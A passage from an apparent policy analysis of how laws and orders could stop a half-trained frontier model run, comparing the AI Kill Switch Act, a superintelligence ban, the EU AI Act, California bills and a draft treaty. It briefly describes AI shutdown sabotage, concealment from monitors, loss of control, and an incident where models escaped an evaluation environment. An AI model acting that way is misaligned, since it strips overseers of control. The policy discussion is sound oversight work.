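where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million weights, and an adapter of width 16 adds only 320,000 more, or 0.3%. An order against changing "the model's weights" would miss this, because $W$ never changes. It would also miss distillation into a different model.

A ban on training doesn't clearly cover averaging checkpoints, because averaging computes no gradients. The order could forbid any change to the weights, but that would also stop the owner from compressing the model. Compression doesn't make the model more capable, so a regulator may not care to prevent it.

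Even if an order forbids training, averaging checkpoints and post-training, the owner still has a raw base model, which staff could use to grade documents or write training text for a successor.

A ban on running the model would also end reinforcement learning, which depends on fresh attempts from the current model. Taken literally, the ban would end annealing too, because every training step begins by running the model on a batch of text. But engineers don't count training as inference, so an order that forbids only inference may still allow annealing. Either order would stop safety tests, so a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the model is would have to exempt some of them.

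A third party could seal the checkpoints by encrypting them and keeping the key. The weights take up 4 TB, and the full set with the optimizer state about 24 TB, so storage is no obstacle. Sealing only the newest checkpoint would achieve little. At the K2-Horizon flagship's halfway point, the previous milestone checkpoint would have had only about 2% less training.

American regulators have ordered the destruction of models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. Destroying a frontier model would waste the computing already done, but the developer would still have the data, the code and the logs. The logs record which settings failed, so a second attempt would probably go more smoothly.

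### What an inspector could check

Annealing is the easiest of these activities to detect. The 10% anneal uses 100,000 chips for a week, and the chips alone can draw 70 megawatts. An inspector with access to power readings or the cluster's job records could see that a large job was running, though not necessarily what it was doing.

Averaging checkpoints on a single server is much harder to spot. Running the model at two bytes per weight takes about 50 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. If the owner compresses the weights to four bits, it takes about 13, which fit in two ordinary servers. Bans on averaging and running therefore depend on control of the files, software that logs every access to them, or employees who report violations. The main practical argument for a seal is that it replaces a ban on many small activities with a check on one set of files, although nobody can prove that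 no other copy exists.

Advance notice of an order could also give the owner time to anneal a checkpoint into a usable model. The shortest anneal in the earlier estimates takes 23 hours on the example cluster, so a day's notice could be enough. An owner who has been annealing branches throughout the run would already have usable models.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office posted a draft dated 13 July, and press accounts of the introduced bill give the same thresholds and penalties.

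The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. It will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, but he could reintroduce it from a stronger position. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House. The roundup adds that the direction of AI policy in the new Congress is still unclear.

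The bill has one test for the technology and another for the company. An AI system is covered technology if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, the example run passes $100 million after about 14% of its planned length. A company is a covered entity if it operates such technology, offers it to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

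Broadband Breakfast takes this to mean that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. On that reading, the bill doesn't cover a model still in training, because the model has no customers or revenue. The text also supports a broader reading. Outside access and revenue determine which companies the bill covers, and those companies must then be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity". A company that qualifies through its existing products might therefore also have to be able to shut down its unreleased models. On either reading, the bill would not cover a start-up whose only model was still in training.

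The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering, among other things, how companies deploy the technology and make its weights available.

Even for a covered model, the Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
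- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation at OpenAI, and Anadolu Agency concluded that it would not necessarily have triggered the law. But the exclusion may not cover the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. The September incident at OpenAI happened during a training run, so a court would have to decide whether training in a reinforcement-learning environment counts as structured testing.

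A model halfway through pretraining is unlikely to cause a covered incident, since nobody has yet trained it to act. The bill does not let the Secretary stop a run on the grounds that the finished model might be dangerous.

### Does "shut down" include annealing?

The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary respond to an incident by ordering "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Its four examples are stopping inference, ending user access, suspending particular accounts or kinds of use, and shutting the technology down.

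An order to stop inference would cover internal use, because the text doesn't distinguish between customers and staff. It is less clear whether an order would cover annealing, because the bill doesn't define "shut down" or contain the word "training". Courts generally try to give each item in a list its own meaning, so shutting down a system should involve more than stopping inference and ending access, and stopping training is an obvious candidate. The four listed actions are also only examples, so the Secretary may order others.

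However, the bill calls its scheme a "deployment-corrections framework". MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu described it in October as a targeted measure that would not prevent anyone from developing models. The narrower reading seems more likely on the present text. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could clarify the matter.

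On the narrower reading, an order could forbid the owner from running a model but still allow training. The owner of the example run could then anneal a checkpoint while the order was in force and, though not allowed to test the result, have a better model ready when the order ended.

A company under an order must "preserve the model weights and telemetry", as reported in the press. It must also notify users where practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, inspections or another forensic review. The preservation duty has no end date and does not explicitly include the optimizer state or earlier checkpoints. The company keeps the files, and annealing a copy would not breach the duty because the original would remain intact.

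The bill also lists milder measures for the Secretary to consider, such as cutting a system's computing power or moving the services that depend on it to "an earlier version of such technology". That earlier version could be a checkpoint from the same run.

Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day. If an order did forbid annealing, an owner who annealed for a week anyway would risk up to $140 million in penalties and use about $35 million of chip time. The total is about half the computing cost of the first half of the run, so the fine alone might not deter an owner who expected the model to earn much more. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, and ignoring a court order carries its own penalties.

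The only penalties in the draft bill are for breaking its requirements. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reported that the bill would make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, but the draft contains no such rule.

### A bill that stops training

A second American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would cover the example run much more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and both versions went to committee. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one.

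The example run would pass that threshold after 2% of its planned length. "Train" covers annealing, and "fine-tune" covers most post-training. "Modify" probably covers averaging, although a developer could argue that averaging creates a new file and leaves the existing checkpoints unchanged. The remaining gap is internal use, because staff could keep running the raw checkpoint during the pause if "deploy" means only offering a model to others. Read narrowly, the AI Kill Switch Act would instead stop inference but not training.

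The permanent ban would depend on what a model could become. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across many tasks. A checkpoint that needs a week of annealing and some post-training might meet that definition long before it could do any of those tasks itself. Someone would then have to predict the finished model's abilities from an unfinished one, and scaling formulas predict loss far better than particular skills.

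### Europe's market rules

The European Commission's power to intervene under the European Union's AI Act concerns a model's availability on the market. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

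The Commission would hear about the example run early. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and its recitals exempt some purely internal uses. The Commission could keep a stopped model from European customers, but Article 93 doesn't mention stopping an anneal or removing a checkpoint from the owner's servers. The provider also keeps the weights of a recalled model.

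If another company trains the model further, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the stopped run, a third is $8.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The 10% anneal uses less than that, and so does an anneal that makes up a fifth of the finished run, at $6.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

Most of the later work would also fit under the one-third limit. In published examples, LLM-jp-4's context extension, K2-Horizon's fine-tuning and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning together add about 12% of pretraining. The 10% anneal brings the total to about 22%, so a buyer could turn a half-trained base model into an assistant without exceeding the limit. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's would easily exceed it.

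This loophole is smaller than it looks, because the test applies to changes to a model that already has a provider under the Act. A buyer that took an unreleased checkpoint, finished training it and put it on the European market under its own name would probably be the provider anyway. The test matters more for a raw checkpoint that is already public, like Trinity-Large-TrueBase.

### California's two bills

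California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so annealing adds to the total. The law also covers a developer who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute, so the owner of the example run is covered from the first day, before the run passes the threshold at 20% of its planned length.

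SB 53 is mainly about transparency. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not let officials order a run to stop.

SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, came closer to addressing a half-finished run. It would have required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of all covered models and derivatives under the developer's control. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies fine-tuned with less than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A copy fine-tuned with more than that could count as a new covered model.

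SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data, which also describes annealing. The 10% anneal would have produced a derivative and the longest anneal a new covered model, and a full shutdown would have included both. Of the American texts compared here, the bill had the clearest account of what stopping includes, but it left the decision to shut down largely with the developer and didn't require anyone to seal or delete the weights.

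### Export controls and a draft treaty

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It did so without a dedicated AI law. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get the model to find and exploit software flaws.

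The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic put the models back online. The quick return is consistent with controls that restricted access but left the company its weights and servers. A similar order against the example run would make little difference to an owner with no customers yet, unless the order also barred foreign staff from working on the model.

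Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting work towards superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and verify the ban by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. It is meant to preserve access to safe current applications, so it is not a general order to destroy existing models.

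Under that limit, the example run could not legally have started. If the agreement took effect when the run was half finished, even the shortest anneal, at $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, would be too large. Averaging four checkpoints of 2 trillion weights takes about $10^{13}$ operations, a hundred-billionth of the limit, so a compute limit alone would not forbid it. The draft's restrictions on some kinds of AI research might cover averaging. An unreleased, half-trained model is not obviously a current application, so governments adopting such an agreement would have to agree separately on what to do with it.

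The thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. The table shows when the example run would reach each one and whether the 10% anneal alone would reach it.

| Rule | Threshold | Share of the planned run | 10% anneal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | $10^{24}$ FLOP | 0.2% | above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2% | above |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | $10^{25}$ operations | 2% | above |
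| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing | 14% | below, at about $35 million |
| SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | 20% | below |

The last column matters if a rule counts only new computing. A limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP on each new job would stop the second half of the run but allow the anneal.

### Objections to kill-switch laws

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act immediately against a cyber intrusion. The Act's text gives him some support, since the Secretary has to determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other officials, and the company then acts "as soon as practicable". Speed matters less for an unfinished model because annealing takes days and further training takes months, but averaging checkpoints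 could be finished before an order arrived.

Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. If Steinhauser is right, even a low minimum would add to current law, though companies might still stop competing to be safer, as Thierer fears.

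A third objection is that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers and could put American ones at a disadvantage. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, makes much the same argument against a pause in development, but he said at the October event where Lieu spoke that he supports a kill switch. He treats the ability to stop a dangerous system as a separate policy from a halt to all training. An order that covered annealing would make that distinction less clear.

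Thierer also worries that an official who can switch off a communications technology could use that power against speech, and he points to First Amendment problems. Similar fears helped to sink a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", according to Reason. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants the companies to hold the switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle.

The company would operate the switch under this bill too. According to Anadolu Agency, Homeland Security would not get direct access to developers' servers. But the company would have to comply while it contested the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could then go to a federal appeals court. Neither step would automatically suspend the order. Stopping an unreleased model cuts off no public service, so the speech objection is weaker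 there than for a chatbot with millions of users.

Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft bill predates Hugging Face's public disclosure of the attack. This counts against another concern Reason reports, that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is "dangerously unclear" who would decide, what a switch would turn off and when using it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name a decision-maker and lists qualifying incidents, though some are vague. For an unfinished model, the hardest objection to answer is the one about what a switch would turn off, because the bill doesn't specify whether that includes training.

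### Should the owner keep a usable model?

Leaving the owner with something valuable makes stopping cheaper. Let $V$ be the value of the finished model and $c$ the cost of finishing it. Suppose the finished model would cause harm $H$ with probability $p$. If the run stops, a share $r$ of the value remains and so does a share $d$ of the risk. Stopping is then worthwhile when

$$p\,(1-d)\,H > (1-r)\,V - c$$

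In an invented example, $V$ is $2 billion, $H$ is $10 billion, and the second half of the run costs $350 million. If stopping means destroying everything, $r$ and $d$ are both zero, and stopping is the better choice only when the probability of harm is above 16.5%. If the developer keeps a model worth 80% as much as the finished one and half as risky, stopping is better when that probability is above 1%. A developer who loses little by stopping is also less likely to fight an order in court or hide early warning signs.

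The result depends mainly on $d$. If the remaining model has 97% of the risk, the required probability goes back up to about 17%, because stopping no longer prevents much. The size of $d$ depends on where the danger comes from. A fault that appeared during reinforcement learning may be absent from the pretrained checkpoint, in which case the owner can keep that checkpoint with little risk. If the danger is general skill in an area like hacking, a model only about five months behind the frontier could have most of that skill once someone has finished the remaining training stages.

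Keeping the weights also preserves evidence. Investigators can reproduce the model's behaviour under controlled conditions and test earlier checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began. MeriTalk describes the bill's preservation duty as a way to help officials investigate failures. Keeping the weights also lets the owner resume the run if a court later overturns the order, whereas an appeal against destruction is worth little once the files are gone. These are reasons to preserve the files, but not to leave them with the owner. Sealing them keeps the evidence and the option to resume while preventing the owner from using the model, but it also removes most of the saving that kept the cost of stopping low. A thief could also steal any stored copy, sealed or not.

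If developers can keep usable checkpoints from a stopped run, they also benefit from being further along when it stops. A developer that expects an order would have reason to train faster, save more checkpoints and anneal branches early. If governments stopped every run on the same day, the companies furthest along would keep the strongest models. Requiring developers to destroy their checkpoints might not remove this incentive. If the requirement applied only to unfinished runs, a developer 95% of the way through would have an even stronger reason to hurry, because it could keep its model only by finishing before the order took effect.

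An order could weaken that incentive by fixing what the owner keeps. Suppose it let every developer keep checkpoints from before $10^{26}$ FLOP and sealed all later ones. The owner of the example run would then keep the same model whether the run stopped at 50% or at 90%. Since $10^{26}$ FLOP is a fifth of the planned run, that model would be about 12 months behind the frontier at the current growth in training compute, compared with five months for the halfway checkpoint. The rule would work only if the owner had saved a checkpoint that early and inspectors could trust the records of how much training each checkpoint had received.
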